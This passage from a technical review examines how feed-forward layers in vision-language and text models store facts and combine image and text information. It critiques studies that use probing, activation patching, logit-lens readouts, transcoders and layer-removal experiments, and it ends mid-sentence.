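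Results from probing classifiers fit this explanation. In the LLaVA models, the classifiers could identify the pictured object from the question's tokens only in the middle-to-late layers and beyond, while in Gemma and Qwen they could do so in every layer. The delay in the LLaVA models resembles the one Biran and colleagues proposed for two-step, text-only questions.

As a causal test, Venhoff and colleagues gave the text-only model the subject's name, saved its early feed-forward outputs, and inserted them into LLaVA as it processed the picture. This corrected LLaVA's answers to 35% of the questions that only the text-only model had got right. Inserting the outputs at random positions corrected 16%. The difference shows that LLaVA can use these outputs, but part of it may arise because the researchers chose the position that a gradient estimate predicted would move LLaVA furthest towards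 the text-only model's answer. The saved outputs also depended on the subject's name, so they could have helped by identifying the subject sooner as well as by supplying facts.

A model can also get around the problem by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is part of the input and passes through every layer, starting with the first. Reasoning helped most models more with pictures than with text, but it didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B.

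The absence of an early site in LLaVA-1.5-7B seems to conflict with Ko and colleagues' finding of strong feed-forward effects at the same model's image tokens. Differences in training probably explain this. Ko and colleagues taught the model facts alongside pictures, so it could learn to store them where image content was ready to use. Venhoff and colleagues tested facts that the language model had mostly learned from text and had to retrieve through layers already good at processing names.

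Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found that the difference between pictures and text extends beyond factual recall. They gave three models five tasks, including counting, arithmetic and judging the mood of a scene, with the same information either in a picture or in words. For each version, they found a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that accounted for at least 80% of the model's performance. They then measured the overlap between the two sets, correcting for chance:

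    overlap = (shared share − chance share) / (1 − chance share)

For example, if 50% of the components in the two sets combined appeared in both, and random sets of the same sizes would share 20%, the corrected overlap would be (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 37.5%. The average was 18%, but the overlap varied strongly by position, from close to zero for components that processed the picture or its text equivalent to 12% at the question's tokens and 38% at the final position. These figures average over attention heads and neurons, so the overlap for feed-forward neurons alone could be higher or lower.

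Different components can still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the picture and text versions. Performance hardly changed when they swapped those at the question's tokens or at the final position, but there was a large drop when they swapped those that processed the picture or its text equivalent. By the time information reaches the end of the prompt, the model seems able to process it in much the same way whether it came from a picture or from words.

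They also back-patched the image tokens' vectors from later layers into earlier ones, which closed a third of the gap between pictures and text on average. In Venhoff and colleagues' test on LLaVA, the same method recovered only 13%, less than inserting the text model's outputs at random positions did. The two studies used different models and tasks, and image vectors from LLaVA's later layers may not be in a form that its early layers can use.

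### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Image content could also reach text knowledge through individual neurons that respond to a concept in both images and text. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for such neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023). According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), they connected an image encoder to a text-only transformer through a single linear layer and left the transformer's weights unchanged. Neurons in the transformer's deeper layers responded consistently to particular visual concepts and helped turn them into words. Intervening on these neurons affected the model's captions.

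The transformer's weights were never trained on images, so these neurons must have learned the vectors they add from text. A neuron that promotes words about horses when a sentence mentions riding could do the same when a picture shows a horse, as long as the linear layer and earlier blocks produce a vector close enough to the neuron's input pattern. The picture's vectors don't have to resemble those of any particular word when they enter the model.

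Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared units on a larger scale in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, comparing vision-language models with text models that specialise in mathematics. They counted a unit as active if zeroing it changed a model's output by more than a set amount on every test problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 6,312 active units between them, of which 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both. Zeroing the shared units reduced accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, to 0.0 in all three vision-language models they tested. Zeroing the same number of random units reduced accuracy less.

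However, most of these units are not feed-forward neurons. Cui and colleagues use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight matrix, and the shared ones are concentrated in the matrices that attention uses to compute its keys. The test inputs also included each model's own written solution, so both models were processing a lot of text. This helps explain why the overlap was so much higher than the 18% that Nikankin and colleagues found. They also counted a component as shared only if it mattered at the corresponding position in both prompts, wherever the prompts could be matched.

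The score of zero is also less informative than it looks. If a unit matters on every problem, the model may need it to produce any sensible text. Random guessing would get some of MathVista's multiple-choice questions right, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers.

Some of the shared units are in feed-forward layers and have recognisable roles. Amplifying one in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the model write words such as "cube", "square" and "round" more often. This experiment used the text model, so it doesn't show that a picture of a cube activates the same unit in Qwen2.5-VL.

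A second intervention gives better evidence that the two kinds of model can use the same weights. For the shared units only, Cui and colleagues added part of the difference between the text model's weights and the vision-language model's:

    W_new = W_vision + β · M(Δ)

Here Δ is a simplified version of the weight difference, M sets it to zero outside the shared units, and β controls how much to add. The change improved performance on mathematical questions about images and largely preserved the models' ability to perceive what the images contained. General damage could explain a score of zero, but not an improvement. However, the update changed attention and feed-forward weights together, so the gain can't be credited to the feed-forward layers alone.

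## Do later feed-forward layers accumulate content from image and text?

Li and colleagues traced two 32-layer models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, and concluded that the late feed-forward layers build up cross-modal content at the final position.

"Cross-modal" content can mean shared content or combined content. Shared content looks much the same whether it came from a picture or from words, like a vector for "dog" that both a photograph and a sentence can produce. Combined content depends on the picture and the text together, like the answer to "Is there a dog in the image?", which can change if either the photograph or the question changes. There is fairly good evidence that vision-language models form shared content, but much less that late feed-forward layers hold combined content, apart from the answer itself.

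### What the tracing experiment measured

The 500 photographs in Li and colleagues' noise experiment came from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The object in the question was always there, so the right answer was always "yes". The researchers restored each component separately for seven groups of tokens:

- image tokens before the object, image tokens showing it, and image tokens after it
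- text tokens near the start of the question, the words naming the object, and text tokens near the end
- the last token of the prompt

The paper describes three stages for the feed-forward layers: the image tokens showing the object matter in early layers, the words naming the object in middle layers, and the final position in late layers. Attention at the final position had its strongest effects in the middle layers. In a separate check on 3,000 questions, the final position's attention to the object's image tokens and to its name rose sharply around layer 15. This is the order we would expect if attention gathers information and later feed-forward layers build on it.

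The paper also describes what each stage contains, from "localized, modality-specific embeddings" to a task-relevant representation. But the researchers measured only the probability of "yes" and didn't project any vector onto words or train a probe, so these descriptions are interpretations of where the effects appeared.

A restored output could raise the probability of "yes" in several ways. Suppose a researcher took a late feed-forward output from a run on a photograph of a dog and inserted it into runs with other questions:

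| What the output carries | "Is there a dog?" | "Is there a cat?" | "Is the photo free of dogs?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The photo contains a dog | "Yes" rises | No change | "Yes" falls |
| The object in the question is present | "Yes" rises | "Yes" rises | "Yes" falls |
| The answer is "yes" | "Yes" rises | "Yes" rises | "Yes" rises |

Li and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the "Is there a dog?" column, where all three possibilities give the same result. One possibility, that the photo contains a dog, depends on the image alone. The other two depend on both the image and the question, though "the answer is 'yes'" contains very little information. To tell the three apart, a researcher would have to change the question as well as the picture, but Li and colleagues used the same question in all three runs.

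Feed-forward layers near the end of the network also have fewer ways to affect the answer. The last one can affect it only directly, so for a yes-or-no question its output can only favour one of the two words or change the model's confidence, whatever else that output represents.

The evidence for the first stage depends on how the researchers grouped the image tokens. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (*Where To Look?*, 2026) found that the image tokens with large causal effects often lie outside the region the question is about, across several models and ways of corrupting the image. Neo and colleagues had found that replacing an object's own tokens did by far the most damage in LLaVA-1.5-7B, at least for small objects. Grouping tokens by where the object appears may therefore work better for some pictures than others.

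### Adding middle-layer outputs to later layers

Li and colleagues also used their results to reduce hallucination, which here means reporting objects that aren't in the picture. Their method works at the final position and needs no retraining. For attention and feed-forward layers separately, it picks the three layers with the highest recovery rates and adds copies of their outputs to up to ten later layers:

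    new_l = out_l + λ · Σ_k R_k · out_k     (for chosen layers k before l)

Here R_k is the recovery rate of layer k, and λ sets the overall strength. The method then rescales the result to the length of the original output, so only the direction changes.

They tested variations of the method with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial part of POPE, a set of 3,000 yes-or-no questions. These questions exploit the fact that some objects often appear together, so a model may report a fork because it sees a plate. The results were:

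| What they added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.96% |
| Attention outputs only | 84.93% |
| Feed-forward outputs only | 85.07% |
| Both | 85.17% |
| Whole hidden states | 84.50% |
| Both, within the first ten layers | 78.46% |
| Both, within the last ten layers | 80.42% |

Li and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers both play a critical role, but their results hardly separate the two. Attention outputs alone gave 96% of the full improvement, and feed-forward outputs alone gave 98%. If each had supplied something the other lacked, the combined gain would have been closer to the sum of the two, about 12 points instead of 6. Adding attention outputs to the feed-forward ones changed about three answers in 3,000, and the researchers had tuned λ separately for each variation.

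These figures fit better with the idea that both kinds of output carry much the same signal, and that strengthening it through either one is enough. This wouldn't be surprising, since a middle feed-forward layer at the final position works on whatever attention has delivered there.

The exact recovery rates also mattered little, since accuracy was still 84.42% when the formula left them out. This result therefore supports the choice of layers more than the measured differences between them. The method also helped newer models less, raising accuracy on POPE from 88.49% to 89.04% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 86.67% to 87.69% in InternVL2-8B.

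Applying the method only to the first ten layers made the model slightly worse than not using it, and applying it only to the last ten gave just a small gain. Li and colleagues propose that early layers don't yet hold enough information about objects, while deep layers "already focus on final output generation". This explanation is plausible but hard to reconcile with their account of the third stage. If the last ten layers are mostly preparing the output, a late feed-forward effect may come from turning existing content into "yes" rather than from accumulating much new content.

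The comparison is also somewhat biased against the last ten layers. Anything the method adds there has few later layers to act through, so a small gain doesn't show that those layers' outputs lack useful content.

### Cues in attention, answers in feed-forward layers

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence about the final position. They edited the relevant part of a picture instead of adding noise, and used 12,647 yes-or-no questions about materials, colours, animals, vehicles, indoor objects, actions and positions. About half of the correct answers were "no", so a general push towards "yes" can't explain their results.

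The edits also changed the picture much less than noise does. For questions about colour, the image encoder's summaries of the edited and original pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.92. Moderate noise lowered the similarity to 0.50. When noise changes the picture this much, restoring a component may bring back general information about the scene as well as about the object.

Wang and colleagues restored clean outputs at the question's tokens and measured the change in the right answer's logit. At the last token, attention had its largest effect before the feed-forward layers did:

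| Model | Attention peak | Feed-forward peak |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layer 16 | Layer 18 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Layer 13 | Layer 23 |

They then applied the logit lens to the attention and feed-forward outputs. In an example about an action, the important attention layers favoured words such as "hold", "woman" and "ski", while feed-forward layers favoured "yes" or "no". They concluded that attention retrieves the relevant cues and that feed-forward layers have more influence on the final decision.

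The cue words may come from the question rather than the picture, though. One of the paper's example questions about actions, "Is the woman holding the skis?", contains all three, and attention at the final position could have copied them from there. In that case, the readout would show that the model had retained information from the question, but not that it had detected a woman or skis in the image.

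The readouts also follow a less clear order than the peaks. When the question was whether a chair was made of wood, the attention outputs started to favour words such as "yes" around layer 9, but the feed-forward outputs did so consistently only after layer 15. From layer 16 to layer 25, the attention outputs increasingly favoured words like "wood", "material" and "color". In the last layer, the feed-forward output favoured the answer, while the attention output favoured formatting such as a line break. If attention was already adding "yes" at layer 9, later feed-forward layers could have been strengthening that answer rather than computing it.

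A feed-forward output that reliably favours the right answer, "yes" or "no", must reflect both the picture and the question, so it contains fused content in a minimal sense. But this is only one bit of information, and a task-relevant representation would normally include more, such as which object the model found and where. The logit lens would probably miss such details because it picks up content that is already in the form of words the model might say next. The readouts therefore support the claim that late feed-forward layers help write the answer, but they don't show whether those layers write anything else.

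Questions with more possible answers would be a better test. To favour "skis" in response to "What is the woman holding?", a feed-forward output would have to carry something specific from the picture. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions to keep the interventions controlled, and they list this as a limitation. Their method for improving the models strengthens helpful attention heads and weakens misleading ones, but doesn't change the feed-forward layers. It raised LLaVA's average accuracy on these yes-or-no questions from 84.7% to 89.5%.

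### Features that respond to pictures and words

A more direct way to learn what feed-forward layers contain is to break their computation into readable pieces. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, did this for all 34 feed-forward layers of Gemma-3-4B-it. They trained a transcoder for each one, which is a much wider layer that learns to produce the same output from the same input:

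    TC(x) = W_dec · top48( ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) ) + b_dec

Only the 48 strongest hidden units (features) stay active at each token, which makes each feature easier to interpret than a typical neuron. Like a neuron, a feature has a pattern that activates it and a vector it adds.

Yang and colleagues looked at which pictures and texts activated each feature. Features that encoded a concept both visually and verbally appeared only from around layer 20. Features in earlier layers mostly responded to either pictures or text. At first sight, this is consistent with cross-modal content accumulating in the later feed-forward layers.

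They also tested whether the features affect the output. They gave the model the text "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance, and activated those for Earth's. Later features and the model's output switched to concepts related to Earth. Later feed-forward layers therefore built on visual content from earlier ones.

This content is common to image and text, not a combination of the two. The text was the same in both runs, and recognising Mars doesn't depend on it. A feature that responds to both a photograph of Mars and the word "Mars" connects the picture to what the model knows from text, but it doesn't show how the model uses a question to choose what to report about the picture.

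The evidence for a boundary at layer 20 also has limitations. People labelled the features by hand, which made quantitative evaluation difficult, and the researchers studied only one model. Yang and colleagues ran the interventions on a version of Gemma in which the transcoders had replaced the original feed-forward layers. They also say that, in tasks such as arithmetic on numbers in a picture, they often couldn't tell features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

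The boundary may also depend on the method used to find it. Krojer and colleagues matched most image tokens to fitting words at every layer by comparing whole vectors in the residual stream. An image token's vector can resemble a word's many layers before any single feed-forward feature responds to both.

### A task vector for pictures and text

Models also form a representation of the task that images and text share. If a prompt lists several foods with their colours and then shows a picture of a strawberry, the model has to infer that it should name the colour. Researchers had found that in text-only models, the vector at the token just before the answer summarises the task, and they called it a task vector. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested whether a task vector from text examples works on pictures.

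They used six tasks, such as naming a food's colour or the young of an animal. They saved the vector after one block in a run with five text examples, then inserted it at the same layer and position in a run that contained only a picture. The inserted vector was the model's only information about the task. For comparison, they also put the text examples directly in the prompt, before the picture:

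| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Inserted task vector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 14% of the time. With the examples in the prompt, models often described the picture or repeated part of the input instead of following the pattern. The task information was available, but the models failed to apply it to the picture.

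The vectors can also come from a model that has never seen images. Luo and colleagues took task vectors from the language models on which LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 are based. Their cosine similarities to the vision-language models' own task vectors were 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. Inserting them gave accuracies of 37% and 52%, slightly better than the vision-language models' own vectors. Training on images apparently left these representations largely unchanged.

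The logit lens showed a similar progression in Idefics2 for text and image examples. For roughly the first half of the layers, the vector before the answer corresponded to the punctuation mark at that position. For the next 40%, it corresponded to the task, with words such as "headquarters" when the task was to name a capital. The answer appeared only in the last 10%. In the middle phase, these vectors mostly clustered by task, whether the examples were pictures or text. The vectors for the examples still clustered by modality at the same depth.

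This is good evidence that there is shared content near the end of the prompt, but not that feed-forward layers produce it. The researchers saved the output of whole blocks, which contains everything that attention and feed-forward layers had written up to that point.

The experiment also required the later layers to use text and image together, since the task came from text and the strawberry from a picture. This could be the combined content Li and colleagues mean, or it could be a sum like the one Chughtai and colleagues found for facts about landmarks, with the task vector raising the scores of all colours and the picture raising the scores of everything to do with strawberries.

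### Splitting the information between image and text

The strongest challenge to the idea of late fusion comes from Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*. They estimated how much the image tokens and the question's tokens tell us about the model's answer at each layer, and divided the total into four parts:

    I(V, L; Y) = shared + image-only + language-only + synergy

V is the average vector over the image tokens, L is the average over the question tokens, and Y is the logit of the right answer. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Shared information is available from either V or L, image-only information only from V, and language-only information only from L. Synergy is information available only from V and L together.

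They applied this to LLaVA-1.5-7B on six kinds of question. Image-only information was highest in the first layers and then declined, while language-only information rose sharply from about layer 19. In the last layer, language-only information averaged 82.4% of the total and image-only information 6.4%. The researchers conclude that the model mostly translates the image into language and then reasons in language, with little fusion of the two. The pattern was very similar in LLaVA-1.6-7B.

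According to the paper's abstract, synergy stays below 2%, but the paper's own figures for the last layer give larger shares:

| Type of question | Language-only | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | 74.5% | 9.0% |
| Choose a category | 48.1% | 11.1% |
| Choose a relation | 93.6% | 3.2% |
| Compare attributes | 95.9% | 3.2% |
| Combine conditions about objects | 92.7% | 2.6% |
| Name an attribute | 97.3% | 2.5% |

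Synergy is still small, but the model may have combined the image with the question anyway. The method counts all content at the question's token positions as language-only, including image content that attention has been carrying there since the first layers.

A small example makes this clear. Suppose the picture and the question each supply one random bit, and the right answer is "yes" if the bits match:

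| Stage | Question's position holds | Language-only | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | Question's bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| After attention brings the picture's bit | Both bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| After a feed-forward layer compares them | Both bits and the answer | 1 bit | 0 |

The image-only and shared parts are zero throughout. Synergy disappears as soon as attention brings the two bits together, before the model has compared them. The numbers don't change when the feed-forward layer then compares them. A model that fully combined image and text at the question's positions would therefore look like one in which language dominates.

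The feed-forward layer leaves the numbers unchanged because it works only on the vector already at its position. It can reorganise the information there, but by this definition only attention can add to it. The late rise in language-only information could mean that attention was delivering more. But Wu and colleagues averaged the vectors over positions and compressed them before making their estimates, so the rise could also come from feed-forward layers putting existing content into a form that is easier to detect. We can't tell from the measurements which happened.

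The low image-only share in the last layer is also unsurprising. Nothing at the image positions can affect the answer by then, so keeping information there would not help the model.

The estimates are also uncertain. The totals average about 22 bits, but the researchers had roughly 900 examples of each question type, and fewer than 10 bits are enough to tell 900 examples apart. The researchers advise caution about the absolute values and rely on the trends.

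The paper's formula sets shared information to the smaller of the information in V and the information in L, so at least one of the image-only and language-only parts should be zero. Yet both are above zero in five of the six types of question. This could happen if each reported value is a sum of several separate estimates.

Wu and colleagues tested their account by stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image in every layer of LLaVA-1.6-7B. If late language-only information were mainly translated image content, this should have reduced that information. For questions about relations, it instead rose from 21.5 to 23.1 bits, and synergy rose by about a quarter. The researchers interpret this as the model compensating less efficiently. But with less access to the image, the answer's logit may have depended more on the question's wording, which would also make the question's tokens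 better predictors of that logit.

### When attention reads the answer from the picture

In some tasks, late layers still take content directly from the image tokens. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) studied the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to list every animal in the image and started its reply with "I see a". A model could have memorised this famous drawing, so they also generated new pictures that look like one animal or the other depending on how they are rotated.

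Direct logit attribution measured what each layer added to the scores of "bird" and "rabbit". Both scores rose sharply from around layer 20. Attention contributed strongly in layers 20 to 26, mostly from image tokens. The final feed-forward layers made both positive and negative contributions, so they seem to have adjusted the two scores rather than steadily building up one interpretation.

Much of the relevant content was already at the image tokens. The logit lens favoured "bird" at some of them and "rabbit" at others. When the researchers set the vectors at one animal's tokens to zero, the probability of naming that animal fell almost to zero. Late attention could therefore get a nearly finished answer from the image tokens. But direct logit attribution doesn't count what attention contributes through later feed-forward layers, so the late feed-forward layers may matter more than these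 figures suggest.

This doesn't fit a general rule that image content first passes into the question's tokens. The type of question is probably part of the reason, since Neo and colleagues also found a direct route for open questions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides broader evidence from patching Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. All three models had two pathways for visual information, and which one dominated depended on the task and the data.

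Takatsuki and colleagues also studied how text changes the model's interpretation of an image, which comes closer to testing whether layers combine content from both. Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the question made "rabbit" much more likely. Information from this cue reached the final position mainly in layers 15 to 20, just before attention to the image made its largest contributions. The researchers had expected the cue to change how the text tokens attended to the picture, but when they tested this by replacing the query vectors, which determine where attention goes, it explained only about 3% of the cue's effect.

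The cue and the picture therefore seem to reach the final position largely independently, and feed-forward layers after about layer 20 receive both. The cue's effect on the answer also depended on the picture, and was almost zero when the picture clearly showed only the other animal.

This looks like a sign that the model combines the two, but addition can produce the same pattern. In the following invented example, the cue always adds 3 to the logit of "rabbit":

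| Picture | Cue | Logit of "bird" | Logit of "rabbit" | Probability of "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | None | 5 | 4 | 27% |
| Ambiguous | Starts with "r" | 5 | 7 | 88% |
| Duck only | None | 9 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Duck only | Starts with "r" | 9 | 3 | 0.2% |

The cue determines the answer for the ambiguous picture and makes almost no difference for the duck, although its contribution is the same in both cases. The softmax accounts for the whole difference, so the feed-forward layers don't have to combine the cue with the picture and could just add a separate contribution from each. Niwa and colleagues distinguished between these two possibilities for questions about years by freezing the feed-forward outputs at the final position. The same test with the duck-rabbit cue would show whether late feed-forward layers do more than add separate contributions.

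## What happens when feed-forward layers are removed or cut off from attention?

Freezing the late feed-forward outputs in the duck-rabbit experiment would stop already trained layers from responding to the cue. A more drastic test is to train a model whose feed-forward layers never receive attention's output. The model can then learn other ways to perform the same computations, so any remaining drop in performance reflects computations that the rest of the network couldn't take over.

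### Feed-forward layers that receive only the token

Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, trained models of this kind at Apple. Every feed-forward layer, whatever its depth, receives the current token's starting vector instead of the residual stream:

    h_next = h + Attn(norm(h)) + FF(norm(embedding))

When a feed-forward layer is cut off from attention's output, it adds the same vector at the token "of" in every prompt, whether the earlier text is about a landmark or a footballer. Attention still reads the whole residual stream, so it can move what the feed-forward layers have added to other positions.

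The researchers trained these models and ordinary ones on 50 billion tokens and compared their perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better):

| Feed-forward layers receive | Parameters | Web text | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The residual stream | 737M | 19.73 | 25.49 |
| Only the token | 1,208M | 20.93 | 27.26 |
| Only the token | 737M | 22.08 | 29.98 |
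| The residual stream | 265M | 23.19 | 32.22 |

In models of equal size, cutting the feed-forward layers off from context raised perplexity on web text by 12%, which is an increase in loss of 0.11 per token. Shrinking the ordinary model to about a third of its size raised loss by 0.16 per token, so the increase from cutting off context was about 70% as large. The proportion was the same on Wikipedia text.

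This probably understates how much ordinary feed-forward layers use context. A model with many attention layers can combine information in other ways when its feed-forward layers can't, because attention weights depend on products of vectors and pass through a softmax.

A compromise design lets three eighths of each block's feed-forward parameters work on the residual stream and keeps the rest token-only. With about 1.2 billion parameters and 150 billion training tokens, it performed nearly as well as the ordinary model. Some feed-forward work clearly benefits from context, but apparently well under half of the parameters need access to it. The paper describes the context-dependent part as linear. If it is exactly linear, it can't combine two inputs the way the toy "Paris" neuron does, and attention must supply most of the nonlinear steps.

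Jaiswal and colleagues also removed one feed-forward layer at a time from the trained models. In the ordinary model, removing layers near either end did the most damage. In the token-only model, removing layers after the first few did less damage. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the ordinary model's pattern to disruption of the residual stream. That makes sense for early layers but less for late ones, which have few layers after them to disrupt. A better explanation may be that late layers are useful mainly because of the context they receive.

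Finally, they halved every feed-forward output in a token-only model with about a billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 36% to 11% on LAMBADA, which asks for the next word of a passage, and from 52% to 32% on easy science questions. On Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense, accuracy fell only from 52% to 50%. They conclude that feed-forward layers matter more for recall than for reasoning. However, the Winogrande score was already near chance, so it had little room to fall. LAMBADA is also an odd example of recall, since the missing word depends on the passage.

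### Attention fixed at random

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small transformers from scratch in three versions that restricted either the feed-forward layers or attention. In the first, the feed-forward weights kept their random starting values. In the second, attention's query and key matrices kept theirs. The third, MixiT, replaced the attention weights with a fixed random matrix, so the mixture of positions that each position received did not depend on the input.

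| Task | Ordinary | Feed-forward frozen | Queries and keys frozen | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list of pairs | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Follow a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 99.89% | 97% | 49% |
| Memorise random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |

Looking up a value requires attention that depends on the input, and it doesn't require trained feed-forward weights. Memorising pairs depends most on training the feed-forward layers. But freezing those layers also halves the number of trainable parameters, so Dong and colleagues calculated how much each parameter stores. There were 512² pairs, and each value was one of 512 numbers, or 9 bits:

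    bits per parameter = 9 · 512² · accuracy / trainable parameters

The ordinary model stored 2.98 bits per parameter, compared with 1.13 when the feed-forward weights were frozen, 2.25 when queries and keys were frozen, and 2.18 for MixiT. Trained attention therefore helps with memorising too. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) found that attention can even memorise alone. In its tests, accuracy grew linearly with the number of parameters in models without a feed-forward layer, but not in a model that had one.

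MixiT also scored 100% on adding two ten-digit numbers and on adding two numbers modulo 599. Its attention only takes weighted sums with fixed weights, so the feed-forward layers perform every nonlinear step apart from normalisation. This is unusually clear evidence that feed-forward layers can compute a new result from what attention delivers, even when the attention weights don't depend on the input. But these were small models that each learned a single task, and a language model might divide computation between attention and feed-forward layers differently.

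Fixed mixing was much less successful on ordinary text. The loss on educational web pages was 3.05 for the ordinary model, 3.16 with frozen queries and keys, and 4.08 for MixiT. The first two losses are surprisingly close, but attention can still depend on the input when the query and key matrices are frozen, because training can change the vectors that go into them.

The frozen feed-forward layers still applied a random nonlinear function, which the trained parts could learn to use, so the perfect lookup score doesn't show that a model could manage without feed-forward layers.

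### Moving feed-forward capacity to other depths

If late feed-forward layers do something that no other part of a model can, a model without them should perform worse. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed feed-forward layers from some blocks before training and enlarged them in the others, keeping the total number of parameters the same. They placed the enlarged layers at the start, middle or end of the network and compared average scores with those of a standard model.

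Putting all the feed-forward capacity in only 10–30% of the blocks usually made models worse, wherever those blocks were. Spreading it over the middle 70% worked well at every size:

| Model | Change in average score with the middle 70% |
|---|---|
| 285M parameters, 12 blocks | +3.8% |
| 570M parameters, 24 blocks | +1.8% |
| 570M parameters, 40 blocks | +3.4% |
| 1.2B parameters, 40 blocks | +1.3% |

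In the 40-block models, this design leaves the last six blocks with attention only. The other placements gave less consistent results. Leaving out early feed-forward layers gave the best 12-block model, while leaving out the last four gave the best 40-block model with 570M parameters. In the 1.2B model, placing feed-forward layers in the first 70% of blocks gave a gain of 0.7%, and placing them in the last 70% gave 0.5%. Differences this small might not appear in another training run.

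Ikeda and colleagues also calculated an importance score for each depth, and the middle layers scored highest. That score is less convincing than the direct comparisons. It divides the loss in each design equally among the blocks without feed-forward layers, and blocks near the centre go without them only in designs that remove them from about half the network or more. Those designs mostly did badly anyway, which makes the central layers look important.

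The safest conclusion is that a model doesn't need feed-forward layers in its last few blocks if earlier blocks can learn to do their work during training. We can't infer from this what those layers do in a standard model, where nothing in training forces earlier blocks to take over that work.

### When a weaker feed-forward layer helps

Removing parts of a trained model gives more direct evidence about standard models, and it sometimes improves the answer. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-block transformer on sequences in which a trigger token appears several times. Half the time, the token after the trigger is specific to that sequence, and the model has to find it in the earlier text. The rest of the time, it is a generic token that is the same in every sequence.

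The full model learned to give the generic token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the sequence-specific token a probability of about 0.98. Attention had learned to find the specific token, and the feed-forward layer had learned to raise the probability of the generic one.

They explain this with a simplified model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. After the first training step on enough data, the generic token's lead over the other tokens is approximately

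    from the feed-forward layer:  η_f · α
    from attention:               η_v · α / N

where α is how often the generic token follows the trigger, N is the number of other tokens, and η_f and η_v are the learning rates. The feed-forward layer gets a strong signal immediately because the trigger is already at its position. Attention initially averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal.

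Something similar happens in Pythia-1B. For "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. When Chen and colleagues kept only the strongest directions in some feed-forward weight matrices, "the" fell to 0.027 and "Spain" rose to 0.300. In the Mary and John task, the same method raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3 at one point in training.

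Late feed-forward layers can therefore work against an answer that is already available. But "the" isn't a mistake here, since the full model goes on to write that Madrid is in the north of Spain. The method also keeps part of each matrix, so the answer "Spain" may still depend on feed-forward layers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt, but lowered it from 82.7% to 82.3% with eight. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.2 points with eight examples, so some of the removed directions are evidently useful.

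### Dropping whole layers

Removing a model's last feed-forward layer can raise its perplexity far more than removing the attention layer in the same block. *ShortGPT* (2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B on 100 samples from a collection of books. Removing the last block's attention layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 7.65, removing its feed-forward layer raised it to 12.35, and removing both raised it to 13.37.

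The paper suggests that this feed-forward layer works as part of the final word classifier. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that deeper layers in Llama 2 generally change the vectors less than early ones, but the last layer changes them most. Both results are consistent with a layer that prepares the output, but they don't show whether it also adds content. They also don't contradict Ikeda and colleagues, because Llama 2 learned to rely on its last feed-forward layer and wasn't retrained after that layer was removed.

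In other tasks, removing attention layers can do more damage than removing feed-forward layers. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) studied a version of Mistral that turns a text into a single vector for search. Dropping 16 attention layers brought its scores close to zero on several datasets, while dropping 16 feed-forward layers left moderate scores on many. A search vector has to summarise the whole text, so gathering information may matter more than choosing a next word.

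Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, dropped whole blocks from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring blocks. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, but removing the first block was catastrophic. In Pythia's parallel design, the first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, so the researchers regard it as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two blocks also ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact.

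In the middle of the network, swapping two blocks did less harm than deleting one. The blocks seem to make additions that the model can use in either order, at least when the blocks are close together. If each block needed the exact result of the one before, swapping them should have been very damaging.

### Stages of inference

From these tests and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages:

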